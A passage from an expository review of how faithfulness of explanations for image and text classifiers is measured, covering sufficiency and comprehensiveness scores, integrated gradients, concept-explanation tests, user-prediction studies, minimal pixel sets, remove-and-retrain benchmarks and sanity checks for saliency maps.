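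The size of the selected part matters as well. An explanation that selects the whole photograph has a perfect sufficiency score of 0 and, if the model's output for a blank image is 0.02, a comprehensiveness score of 0.88, but we can't learn from it which parts the model used. A fair comparison therefore needs explanations that select parts of equal size and, ideally, randomly chosen parts of that size as a control.

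The looser round-trip test resembles the sufficiency measure, with the rebuilt image in place of $x^R$. It has no counterpart to comprehensiveness, because a reconstruction is a new image and does not specify what to remove from the photograph. This is a major reason a successful round trip provides little evidence of what the model needed.

DeYoung and colleagues found that one explanation method can score higher than another on plausibility but lower on a measure of faithfulness. They used several methods to score words for a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, then compared the scores with passages that people had marked as evidence. Attention weights, which the model computes to weight each word, agreed with people better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect). But LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, the measure of faithfulness, averaged over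 several amounts of removed text (0.187 against 0.129). Random scores achieved 0.259 for agreement and 0.058 for comprehensiveness.

Both of DeYoung and colleagues' measures depend on how the model responds to inputs with pieces missing, which it may never have seen in training. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) exploits this by adding a detector that recognises cut texts, so that the system can respond to them differently. On a set of medical articles, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.13 to 0.61 and that of randomly chosen explanations from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's score on its task stayed at 58.2. A high comprehensiveness score can therefore reflect how a system treats cut inputs rather than how it handles complete ones.

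### Dividing the score among the parts

Heatmaps give each part of the input a number, so researchers can also check whether the numbers add up correctly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) calls one such requirement completeness. If $F$ is the model's output, $x'$ is a baseline such as a black image and $\phi_i$ is the amount credited to part $i$, then

$$\sum_i \phi_i = F(x) - F(x').$$

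In the street-sign example, completeness requires the contributions to add up to $0.90 - 0.02 = 0.88$, but it doesn't determine how that total is divided. Crediting 0.44 to the sign and 0.44 to the rest satisfies it, and so does crediting all 0.88 to either one.

The paper introduced integrated gradients, a method that satisfies completeness. The method changes the baseline into the photograph in small steps and adds up how strongly each pixel affects the output along the way. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original claims that the method was unique, and gives four sets of conditions that only integrated gradients meets. But showing that only one method meets certain conditions does not show that those conditions amount to faithfulness.

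Yeh and colleagues' measure, infidelity, tests many changes to the input instead of one. For a change $I$, the contributions imply that the output should fall by $I^{\top}\phi$. Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction:

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\!\left[\left(I^{\top}\phi - \big(f(x) - f(x-I)\big)\right)^2\right].$$

A lower score is better, and the score depends on which changes the researcher includes. If the only change replaces the whole input with the baseline, the best explanation's contributions satisfy completeness once they are scaled by that change. Yeh and colleagues show that other choices lead to other well-known explanation methods, so differences in the changes considered can account for much of the disagreement between those methods.

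In the street-sign example, hiding the sign lowers the probability by 0.10 and hiding the rest lowers it by 0.05. If we test only these two changes, contributions of 0.10 and 0.05 have an infidelity of zero, but they add up to 0.15, far short of the 0.88 that completeness requires. If we also test hiding everything, and count the three changes equally, the lowest infidelity any heatmap of the two parts can reach is 0.059, with contributions of about 0.34 and 0.29. It cannot reach zero because the effects of hiding the two parts do not simply add up.

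### What to do when the measures disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their example has an input with four parts and three explanations, each ranking a different pair of parts highest. For this example, they measure infidelity by removing one part at a time. The results below are rescaled so that the full input scores 1.

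| Highest-ranked parts | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | **0** | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.064 | **0.65** | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | **0.95** |

Each explanation is best by one measure. The model in the example is not obviously strange, since revealing more of the input never lowers its score.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures can disagree without two of them being wrong. A highlighted region could mean that the model needs the region, that the region is enough on its own, or that changing it would lower the score by a certain amount. An explanation can't be accurate or inaccurate until someone specifies which of these it claims. They think that choice should depend on what the explanation will be used for.

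They use the example of lenders in the United States, who must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A standard method based on Shapley values, which divide joint effects between their causes, assigns 2 to each of the first two factors. A notice listing two reasons would therefore name late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the omitted factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named ones. This is a serious fault if the notice is meant to help applicants find consequential errors in their records.

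The same approach works for place recognition. An engineer who wants to know whether a robot will still find its way when a van hides a sign should care about comprehensiveness. One who wants to store only a small crop of each photograph should care about sufficiency.

But choosing a measure that suits the purpose does not by itself show that an explanation agrees with the model's decision process. Shanklin and colleagues analyse eight measures, all of which compare an explanation with the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. They do not cover tests that change the model itself. Scores on altered inputs are better evidence about the process than a single decision, because they can distinguish reliance on cars from reliance on buildings, but they are still outputs and do not show the process directly.

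### Rebuilding the output from concepts

Concept explanations can be tested without removing anything. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, a paper from the computer-vision conference CVPR, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) measure how well the model's output can be rebuilt from the explanation. They study methods that automatically find concepts as directions in the network's internal representation and assign each concept an importance for each category.

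Their measure, called SURF, combines the concepts by simple addition. If $h$ is the embedding that enters the classifier's final layer, $c_{i,k}(h)$ is how strongly it shows concept $k$ for category $i$, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is that concept's importance, the rebuilt score is

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, c_{i,k}(h).$$

SURF then compares the rebuilt scores with the real ones for every category. It reports the average difference in raw scores. It also converts both sets of scores to probabilities, $p_i$ and $\hat p_i$, and reports the average of $\tfrac12\sum_i |p_i - \hat p_i|$ over images. This second error is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

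To check the measure, Kumar and Ahuja started with a perfect explanation, which used the final layer's own weights as concepts and importances. When they replaced the importances with random numbers, an older measure, from a method called ICE, still gave a perfect score. That measure rebuilds the embedding from the concepts, feeds it back to the original model and compares the outputs. It is effectively a round-trip test, and it can't detect wrong importances because it never uses them.

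SURF did detect the change, with the probability error rising from 0 to 0.862. But the rebuilt scores still picked the same top category as the model for 97.5% of images. Matching labels is therefore very weak evidence that an explanation has weighted its concepts correctly. (The check favours SURF somewhat, since the perfect explanation has exactly the form that SURF assumes.)

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven existing methods on a ResNet-50 that classified photographs of objects, with five concepts per category.

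| Method | Same top category | Probability error |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| C-SHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. In another test, on a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, the sparse autoencoder's rebuilt estimates differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average and CDISCO's by 32.6 years. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily as the number of concepts increased.

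This is strong evidence against reading these explanations as complete accounts of the final layer, but weaker evidence against more modest readings. Most of the methods find a category's concepts using only images of that category, and Kumar and Ahuja give this as one reason for the large errors on other images. An explanation of why a photograph of a piano scored highly as a piano could be accurate even if its concepts give nonsense for photographs of crabs.

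SURF avoids the fault in ICE's measure because the explanation has to produce the output through a sum that a person could follow, without using the original model. But like the round-trip test, it compares only outputs, so it can miss a wrong explanation. Suppose a category's score is twice the strength of "tower", and every test photograph shows a tower and a bridge equally strongly. An explanation that credits only the bridge, with an importance of 2, would have no error. Kumar and Ahuja's definition of faithfulness would expose the mistake because it requires agreement on every possible input, but an experiment can only test the images available.

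Even agreement on every input would not determine which concepts are right. If the score is $2h_{\text{tower}} + 2h_{\text{river}}$, we can describe it exactly with either two concepts or a single "riverside tower" concept that combines them. The final layer is also the easiest place to apply the measure, because the network's computation there is a weighted sum. SURF does not apply to earlier layers, so it can't show how the network detected the tower.

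The measure could be adapted to place recognition. When all embeddings have length 1, the search ranks stored photographs by $q \cdot a$, which is also a weighted sum of the numbers in the query's embedding. Each stored photograph would take the place of a category, and a concept explanation would have to reproduce the query's similarity to all of them. The measure wouldn't apply to a reconstruction, because a reconstruction doesn't assign importances to anything.

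*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) instead changes or removes a concept inside the network and measures how the output responds. Kumar and Ahuja reject removal tests as unreliable, because it is hard to remove one concept without disturbing others, and the altered representation may be unlike anything the network normally produces. These problems are real, but SURF can't replace such tests, because removing the tower while keeping the bridge would expose the false explanation above.

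### Whether people can predict the model

Another criterion is whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested this with 1,150 participants. Each participant first studied images along with the model's answers, and some also saw heatmaps. They then predicted the model's answers for new images with no heatmaps available. The usefulness of a method was the ratio

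$$\text{Utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training with explanations}}{\text{accuracy after training without them}},$$

combined over three rounds of training. Hiding the heatmaps during the test matters, because a visible explanation can simply give away the answer. Participants in Giulivi and colleagues' study, for instance, could look at the reconstructions while they guessed the label.

In the first task, a model distinguished huskies from wolves mainly by the background, such as snow or grass. Grad-CAM heatmaps had a utility of 1.34. After the first round, participants who had seen them correctly predicted 77.6% of the model's answers, compared with 55.7% for those who had not. A control group saw maps of visually striking regions, unrelated to the model, and these maps had a utility of 0.95. Grad-CAM's utility fell to 1.10 for classifying leaves and to 0.90 for a varied set of photographs,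 half of which the model had misclassified. On the photographs, none of the six methods helped participants more than having no explanation.

Colin and colleagues also found that none of the faithfulness measures they examined predicted which methods would help people. The measures could still be sound, because a faithful explanation isn't always useful. As the paper points out, a complete list of a network's weights is perfectly faithful but useless to a person.

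*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested heatmaps and explanations based on example image patches with nearly 1,000 participants. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated their confidence that the prediction was correct. They found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing. In the other task, they saw four predictions for the same image, each with its explanation, and had to pick the correct one without seeing the category names, so that they could not rely on what they already knew. They chose correctly only about 40% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

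The first HIVE result is good evidence that explanations can be plausible even when the model is wrong, but it isn't evidence that those explanations were unfaithful, because a faithful explanation of a mistake might also look convincing. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also objects that HIVE asked for finer ratings than people can give reliably, presented the example patches differently from how the models use them, and hid how strongly each patch matched.

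Jacovi and Goldberg reject user performance as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust explanations that highlight words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to the model's reasoning.

People can also predict a model's output correctly without understanding the model. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a review of several years' work at Oregon State University, notes that people and well-trained networks are both very good at most visual tasks. Their answers will often match even if they have nothing else in common. In several of the group's studies, simple heatmaps increased people's trust in a network without improving their predictions of its output, and sometimes made those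 predictions worse. The review suggests asking people to predict the outputs of a series of networks that differ in accuracy, so that being good at the task helps them less.

Colin and colleagues' design deals with part of this objection, since the two groups are equally skilled and only one sees the explanations. But participants could still learn a wrong rule that happens to work. A participant might decide that the model responds to snow when it responds to any large pale area, and would predict its output correctly until the test included a husky on a white carpet. Correct predictions are therefore stronger evidence of understanding when the test includes images for which the rival rules give different predictions.

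## Which parts of an image are enough for the decision, and which are needed

A decoder preserves a decision by making a new picture. We can also preserve it by removing as much of the original photograph as possible without changing the label. Everything that remains comes from the photograph, so no decoder's prior can have added it. A part of an image is sufficient for a decision if the decision stays the same when we remove everything else, and necessary if removing that part changes the decision. DeYoung and colleagues' sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores measure these two properties. An image can have many parts with one property and none with the other.

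### Cutting scenes down to a minimum

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, tested how much of a photograph a scene classifier needs. They had trained the network, which had AlexNet's design, on 2.4 million photographs in 205 categories. A program divided each photograph that the network classified correctly into regions, then repeatedly removed the region whose removal lowered the correct category's score least, until the network gave the wrong category. The last image before the mistake contained approximately the least that the network needed to classify the scene correctly.

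In a second version, the program removed objects that people had already outlined and named, which let Zhou and colleagues count what remained.

| Scene | Objects that remained, and how often |
|---|---|
| Bedroom | bed 87%, wall 28%, window 21% |
| Art gallery | painting 81%, picture 58% |
| Amusement park | carousel 75%, ride 64%, roller coaster 50% |
| Bookstore | bookcase 96%, books 68%, shelves 67% |

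Nearly every bedroom has walls, and they often fill more of the photograph than the bed does. The low figure for walls suggests that being common or large does not fully explain why beds remained.

Zhou and colleagues also asked paid workers to name what activated each of the 256 units in the network's last convolutional stage. The number of units that detected a kind of object correlated at 0.84 with how often that object was the most useful one for identifying a scene, and at only 0.54 with how common it was. This supports their conclusion that the network recognises scenes partly by detecting objects. But 115 of the units did not detect objects, and they accept that the network may also use textures or other features. The second version of their procedure could not have revealed the use of such features, because it could only remove or keep objects.

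### Pixels that mean nothing to people

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, removed individual pixels instead of objects, and what remained looked very different. They searched for a minimal set of pixels $S$ such that

$$f_c(x_S) \ge \tau,$$

where $f_c$ is the network's confidence in its chosen category $c$, $\tau$ is a threshold such as 0.99, and $x_S$ is the image with every pixel outside $S$ set to the average colour. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten categories, the sets averaged less than 5% of the image, or about 50 pixels.

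Carter and colleagues then kept only the top 5% of pixels in each test image. A ResNet18 classified 94.8% of these partial images correctly, compared with 95.2% of the full images, and was slightly more confident on the partial ones. Four people averaged 19.2% accuracy on partial images, where guessing would give 10%. On larger photographs, Inception v3 needed 9.1% of the image on average to reach 90% confidence. For a pizza, these pixels were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table. For a traffic light, they included patches of sky.

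Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, where a model finds strong evidence for a category in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. These parts are a faithful account of what is sufficient for the decision, since anyone can run the network on them and get the same answer, but they are implausible as an explanation. Carter and colleagues argue that if a model relies on nonsensical patterns, a faithful method should output them, and that a method biased towards what people expect could mislead users into thinking the model works as intended. A street decoder has this bias, so it could mislead users in the same way.

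It is harder to tell whether the sets reveal a flaw in the network or in the test. An image with 95% of its pixels blank is unlike anything in the training data. There are also more than $10^{86}$ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, so an extensive search might find combinations that happen to trigger the network's decision, much as Nguyen and colleagues' program found fooling images. In that case, the sets would show how the network behaves on strange images but reveal little about how it classifies ordinary ones.

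Some of Carter and colleagues' own results fit this suspicion. When they retrained the ResNet18 from different starting weights, the new copy correctly classified only 25.8% of the first copy's remnants. For another network, the chosen pixels clustered along the bottom edge of the image because of how the search broke ties.

Carter and colleagues respond by training new networks on the remnants alone. A ResNet18 trained this way reached 95.0% accuracy on the remnants of test images, compared with 51.3% for one trained and tested on random 5% subsets of pixels. Networks of one design could also learn from remnants found with another. Carter and colleagues conclude that the remnants contain real patterns in the data, and that the benchmark allows networks to succeed without recognising objects.

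This is good evidence that the sets are not accidents, but it shows what a new network can learn from the pixels, which may differ from what the original network used when it had the whole photograph. The experiments establish that the original network can be confident without an object, but not that it ignores the object when there is one.

Another of their experiments suggests that the network and the test are both partly at fault. They trained and tested networks with a random fifth of the pixels blanked out. The sufficient sets grew, as we would expect if small sets depend partly on how the network handles unfamiliar blanks. The ResNet18's accuracy on photographs with blur, noise and other corruptions also rose from 75.1% to 80.4%, while its accuracy on clean photographs fell by one percentage point. This means the ordinary network had a weakness worth correcting.

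### Masks that also match the network's activity

One way to connect a small set of pixels with the original computation is to require that the network respond to both images in a similar way internally. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, train a small network to produce a mask $m$ for a photograph $x$, with 1 for each pixel to keep and 0 for each pixel to remove. The main parts of the training penalty are

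$$\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\, d\big(\phi_\ell(x),\ \phi_\ell(m \odot x)\big) + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{area}(m) + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{roughness}(m).$$

Here $\phi_\ell$ is the classifier's activity at stage $\ell$, $d$ is a distance and $m \odot x$ is the masked photograph. The second term favours small masks, and the third favours connected regions over scattered pixels. Other terms preserve the label and the category probabilities, and require the label to stay the same when random values replace the removed pixels. This last requirement excludes masks that work only against a blank background.

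The mask kept about 5% of the pixels in a photograph of a dog and about 2% in one of an otter, where most were on the face and fur. When a ResNet-18 mistook a wooden toilet seat for a paintbrush, the mask kept the decorative print on the seat. The print may explain the mistake, and someone could test this by photographing a plain seat.

These masks are small because of the area penalty, which shrinks the mask but makes the match worse. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), who extended the method to more classifiers in *EXP-CAM*, found that the matching terms alone kept nearly the whole image. They also adjusted the penalties for each picture, using an area weight of 15 for a house finch and 80 for a window shade on the same type of classifier. How much of a photograph counts as minimal therefore depends on these settings.

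In the dog example, removing the background raised the classifier's confidence from 0.26 to 0.53, although one of the terms was supposed to keep the probabilities the same. Part of the background had evidently counted against the answer. A complete explanation of the original 0.26 would have to include that part, but a search for sufficient evidence discards it. Suhail and colleagues present individual examples without averages over a test set, so the masks are better treated as hypotheses about particular decisions than as results of a method with known reliability.

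### Hiding parts of a street

To test which parts of an image are needed, researchers start with the complete photograph and hide part of it. Arandjelović and colleagues did this by sliding a grey square across street photographs. Besides the place-recognition network and the scene classifier, they tested an AlexNet trained to classify objects. The AlexNet responded strongly to cars, which the place-recognition network largely ignored, and to round shapes, which are useful for distinguishing the 12 kinds of ball among its categories.

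This was good early evidence that training for different tasks makes networks sensitive to different things. But the test measured changes in the embedding, and as the tower and river example showed, an embedding can change a lot without affecting which of two places matches better. To test the decision, we could hide each region of the query in turn and measure how much this reduces the matched photograph's lead over the best-matching photograph from another place.

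In *Deep Visual City Recognition Visualization*, Shi, Khademi and van Gemert (2019) later trained four networks to tell Tokyo from Pittsburgh and used Grad-CAM heatmaps to look for the objects behind their decisions. Signboards and fences stood out only in Tokyo, and skyscrapers and the ground only in Pittsburgh. All four networks were at least 98% accurate, yet their heatmaps differed considerably. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference per pixel was between 0.31 and 0.45 for networks of different designs, and between 0.23 and 0.27 for two trainings of the same design. Shi and colleagues did not hide the highlighted regions to check whether the decisions depended on them.

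Deletion and insertion tests check how well a heatmap ranks pixels by their importance to the model's score. The usual deletion test removes pixels in order, starting with the highest ranked, and plots the score as more are removed. If the ranking is good, the score should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with a blank image and adds pixels in the same order, so the score should rise quickly.

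Durrieu, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models*, applied both ideas to the kind of problem posed by GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a street-level image was taken. They trained a ResNet50 on 100,000 photographs from France, India and Japan, and it named the right country for 87.4% of test photographs. Their procedure then had four steps:

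1. A heatmap method such as Grad-CAM++ marks the regions that seem to have influenced the answer.
2. A segmentation model, which divides an image into separate objects and surfaces, outlines candidates such as cars and signs.
3. A program scores each candidate by how much of it the heatmap marks strongly, its average value on the heatmap and the value at its centre. It discards low scores and near duplicates, and draws a slightly padded rectangle around each remaining candidate.
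4. The researchers hide the rectangles, or hide everything else, and measure how often the classifier is still right.

The tests used 600 photographs, with random rectangles of similar size and coverage as a control. In every configuration, hiding the chosen rectangles harmed the model's performance more than hiding random ones, and keeping only the chosen rectangles preserved more correct answers than keeping only random ones. The chosen rectangles contained vehicles, walls, street signs and road markings, among other things.

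The control with random rectangles makes this much stronger evidence than a heatmap alone, but random rectangles can land on empty sky or bare road, while the chosen ones contain objects. Choosing objects at random would show how much the heatmap itself contributes. Because the rectangles are padded, one around a sign also includes some of its surroundings. Comparisons between segmentation models are less informative, because a model that finds more objects also covers more of the photograph. Durrieu and colleagues suggest that this is why SAM2, one of the three models they compared, did badly on deletion. They leave open whether people would use the same evidence.

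### When several cues are each enough

Suppose a classifier can recognise a street from either its sign or a distinctive façade. If a deletion test hides one at a time, the decision doesn't change, because the other is still visible. The test therefore identifies neither as important, although the classifier would fail if both were hidden.

| What is hidden | Either cue is enough | Both cues are needed |
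|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Right | Right |
| The sign | Right | Wrong |
| The façade | Right | Wrong |
| Both | Wrong | Wrong |

In the first case, either cue is sufficient on its own, so neither is necessary. The second case requires both cues, so keeping one at a time identifies neither. Running both kinds of test distinguishes the two cases, but the number of combinations grows quickly with more cues. Twenty regions can be hidden or visible in $2^{20}$ ways, which is over a million for a single photograph.

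Woodward's account of causes, in which we change one thing and hold others fixed, also covers this case if we choose carefully what to hold fixed. If we keep the façade hidden, hiding the sign changes the answer. The sign is therefore a cause of the decision under some conditions, even though the decision in the original photograph did not depend on it alone.

Cutting an image down hides redundancy in a different way, because the search stops at one sufficient set and discards the others. In the bedroom photographs that Zhou and colleagues cut down, the bed remained 87% of the time, but a lamp and a bedside table might have been enough in many of the same photographs. To find out how often the network needed the bed, we would have to remove only the bed from each complete photograph. We could also blank out the first sufficient set. If the network still gives the same answer, the rest of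 the photograph contains a second sufficient set, which we could find by searching again.

A robot that can recognize a place without its sign today may need the sign when scaffolding covers the façade. An engineer who trusts a test that deletes one part of the image at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that signs don't matter.

### Whether blanked images are a fair test

All these tests run the model on images with pieces missing, and the model may fail on them because it has never processed such images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. A ResNet-50 classified 76.7% of complete photographs correctly, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. When they trained the same kind of network from scratch on photographs altered the same way, it reached 63.5%.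 Most of the useful information was therefore still there, and the first network failed mainly because the altered images were unfamiliar.

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They remove the pixels that a heatmap method ranks highest from every training and test image, train new networks on the modified images, and measure their accuracy. The more accuracy drops, the better the heatmap method scores. They checked the test on artificial data in which only 4 of 16 inputs carried any information, using a deliberately bad ranking that placed those 4 last. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed the useless inputs without retraining, which made the bad ranking look good, but when they retrained, it did not fall until they began removing the informative inputs.

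On real photographs, three standard heatmap methods, including integrated gradients, did no better than a random ranking. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine heatmaps from many noisy copies of an image, clearly beat it.

Retraining makes it harder to explain a particular model, because the network tested at the end is a different one. If the original relied on the sign and the new network learns to use the façade, accuracy stays high even though the heatmap correctly marked the sign. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy in ROAR may not drop until every redundant copy of the information is gone, and they remove different amounts to look for a sudden fall. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports such a case on CIFAR-10, where, with integrated gradients and two other methods, accuracy held steady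 until 70% of the pixels were gone.

The blanks can also give away the answer. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, express this with information theory. If $C$ is the category, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image with pixels removed, then

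$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid x').$$

The left side of the equation is what a retrained network can learn about the category. The first term on the right is what it can learn from the remaining pixels, which is what the test is supposed to measure. The second is what it can learn from the shape of the mask. When the blanks are easy to spot, the network can work out the mask from the image, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets the second. To measure this effect, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone. It reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85% for a network given complete photographs.

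This result weakens Carter and colleagues' reply to their critics. Carter and colleagues chose each set of pixels to preserve the first network's answer, so the pixels' positions may encode that answer, and the new networks could have learned to predict it from the positions. The positions in random subsets don't encode the answer. Rong and colleagues tested masks made from heatmaps, so the size of the effect for Carter and colleagues' pixel sets is unknown. Training a network on the positions alone would measure it.

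Rong and colleagues' own test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the missing pixels harder to spot. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours have a weight of $\tfrac16$ each and the four diagonal ones $\tfrac1{12}$ each. If the neighbours are missing too, ROAD solves for all the missing pixels together. The original network then classifies the result without retraining.

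The change made the test more consistent. Researchers can remove either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked pixels first, and both orders should favour the same heatmap methods. With a fixed filler colour and no retraining, the two rankings of eight methods had a correlation of 0.01, or almost no agreement. With the new filler, the correlation was 0.58. Retraining also hardly changed the rankings once the new filler was used, and skipping it cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. Rong and colleagues note that some inconsistencies remain. Averaging neighbours also works best for small gaps, because filling a gap the size of a car leaves a smooth blur unlike anything on a real street.

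A heatmap can score better on either test without explaining the model better. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred existing heatmaps and tested them again. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it can't add information about the model, but it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and in 78 of 81 with ROAD. One reason is that, with blurred heatmaps, the tests remove solid patches instead of scattered pixels. A network retrained on bird photographs was 71.0% accurate with a random half of the pixels removed, but 28.2% accurate with one random rectangle of the same area removed. Durrieu and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing rectangles with rectangles.

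Song and colleagues also give an example of how a worse explanation can score higher. Suppose each image has two features and only the first reveals the category. Some models rely on the first and others on the second. A truthful explanation identifies whichever feature the model uses, but when that is the second, removing it doesn't lower a retrained network's accuracy. A rule that always picks the first feature scores higher, even though its choice doesn't depend on the model. ROAR can therefore give a method a high score for locating useful information in the data, whether or not the model being explained used it.

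In place recognition, researchers can test the network on photographs of the same spot from another day, when the parked cars have gone and the real street is visible, instead of covering the cars with a grey square or a smear. The light, the season and the camera's exact position may also have changed, so researchers would need many pairs of photographs, including pairs in which the cars stayed and the other things changed.

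## Tests that heatmaps and feature pictures have failed

Deletion tests change only the photograph. Researchers have also tested visual explanations by changing the network, or by building one where they know in advance what evidence it uses. In these tests, several popular methods produced convincing images that had little connection to the network's decision.

### A heatmap that redraws the photograph

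Guided backpropagation, a heatmap method from 2014, is the closest parallel to rebuilding a street from an embedding, because it also produces a recognisable picture by working backwards through a network. For a photograph of a cat, it typically gives a crisp drawing of the face and whiskers, which people take as the evidence for the label "tabby". Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) showed that the method mostly recovers the photograph itself, in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*.

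The method modifies the gradient, which measures how much a category's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. A program computes the gradient by passing numbers backwards from the score to the pixels. On the way, it meets units that output $\max(a, 0)$, where $a$ is the unit's input. If $R$ is the number that arrives at such a unit from above, the number $T$ that continues downwards is

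$$T_{\text{gradient}} = \mathbb{1}[a>0]\,R, \qquad T_{\text{guided}} = \mathbb{1}[a>0]\,\mathbb{1}[R>0]\,R,$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The only difference is that guided backpropagation discards negative numbers on the way back.

Nie and colleagues worked out the effect of this change in a small network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Its first layer compares each patch $p$ of the photograph with many filters $w_i$, and a filter fires if $w_i \cdot p > 0$. If $v_i$ is the weight that connects filter $i$ to the score, the map for that patch is proportional to

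$$\sum_i h(v_i)\,\mathbb{1}[w_i\cdot p>0]\,w_i,$$

with $h(v)=v$ for the gradient and $h(v)=\max(v,0)$ for guided backpropagation. The photograph then reappears in four steps:

1. Only the filters that fire contribute, and these all point at least partly in the direction of the patch.
2. In the ordinary gradient, about half of the weights $v_i$ are negative, so the filters largely cancel and leave noise.
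3. Guided backpropagation removes the negative weights, so the remaining filters add up. They differ at random in every direction except that of the patch, so their sum points along the patch.
4. The same happens for every patch, and together the patches form the photograph.

For example, let the patch be $(1, 0)$ and let the filters that fire be $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$, each present twice, once with $v = 1$ and once with $v = -1$. The gradient sums to zero. Guided backpropagation gives $(1,2)+(1,-2) = (2,0)$, a brighter copy of the patch that does not depend on the category.

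The recovery works because the filters are small. Larger patches need more filters for the random differences to cancel. In the experiments, a random network with 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels produced a recognisable image of a cat, while one with 4,096 units, each connected to the whole image, produced noise.

Training makes the recovery partial because the early layers of VGG-16, a standard classifier, come to respond mainly to edges. Outlines remain and plain background disappears. This filtering depends on what the network has learned, but hardly at all on the category being explained. When Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda almost imperceptibly so that VGG-16 labelled it a busby, a tall fur hat, the gradient map changed greatly but the guided map stayed almost the same. The guided map was also nearly unchanged when they kept the trained convolutional layers and randomised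 the layers after them.

These pictures are in one respect weaker evidence than a street rebuilt by a decoder, because the decoder receives only the embedding. Guided backpropagation receives the photograph's content through the pattern of filters that fired, so its picture can show details that the later layers no longer contain. Shu's control experiment showed the same dependence on the photograph, since the image resembled whichever one supplied the matrices.

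### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test for this kind of failure. If a heatmap reflects what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the heatmap. They took Inception v3, an image classifier, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output. At each stage they compared the new heatmap with the original.

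Randomizing the network's weights changed the gradient and Grad-CAM maps, but not the maps from guided backpropagation or Guided Grad-CAM, even after all the weights were random. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together.

The result for integrated gradients depended on whether the researchers kept the signs of the values. When they ignored the signs, the maps stayed similar to the original, and the outline of a bird remained visible through several stages of randomisation. With the signs kept, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The method multiplies a measure of sensitivity by each pixel's difference from a baseline, so the photograph is visible in the map regardless of what the network has learned.

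In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the label. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network, produced very similar pictures.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later found that all the tested methods that leave the gradient computation unmodified were sensitive to randomised weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the same test to a new type of classifier and takes the large change in the heatmaps as a sign that they mark what the model relies on. That inference is too strong, because the test shows only that a heatmap depends on the weights, and such a heatmap can still mark things the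 model does not rely on.

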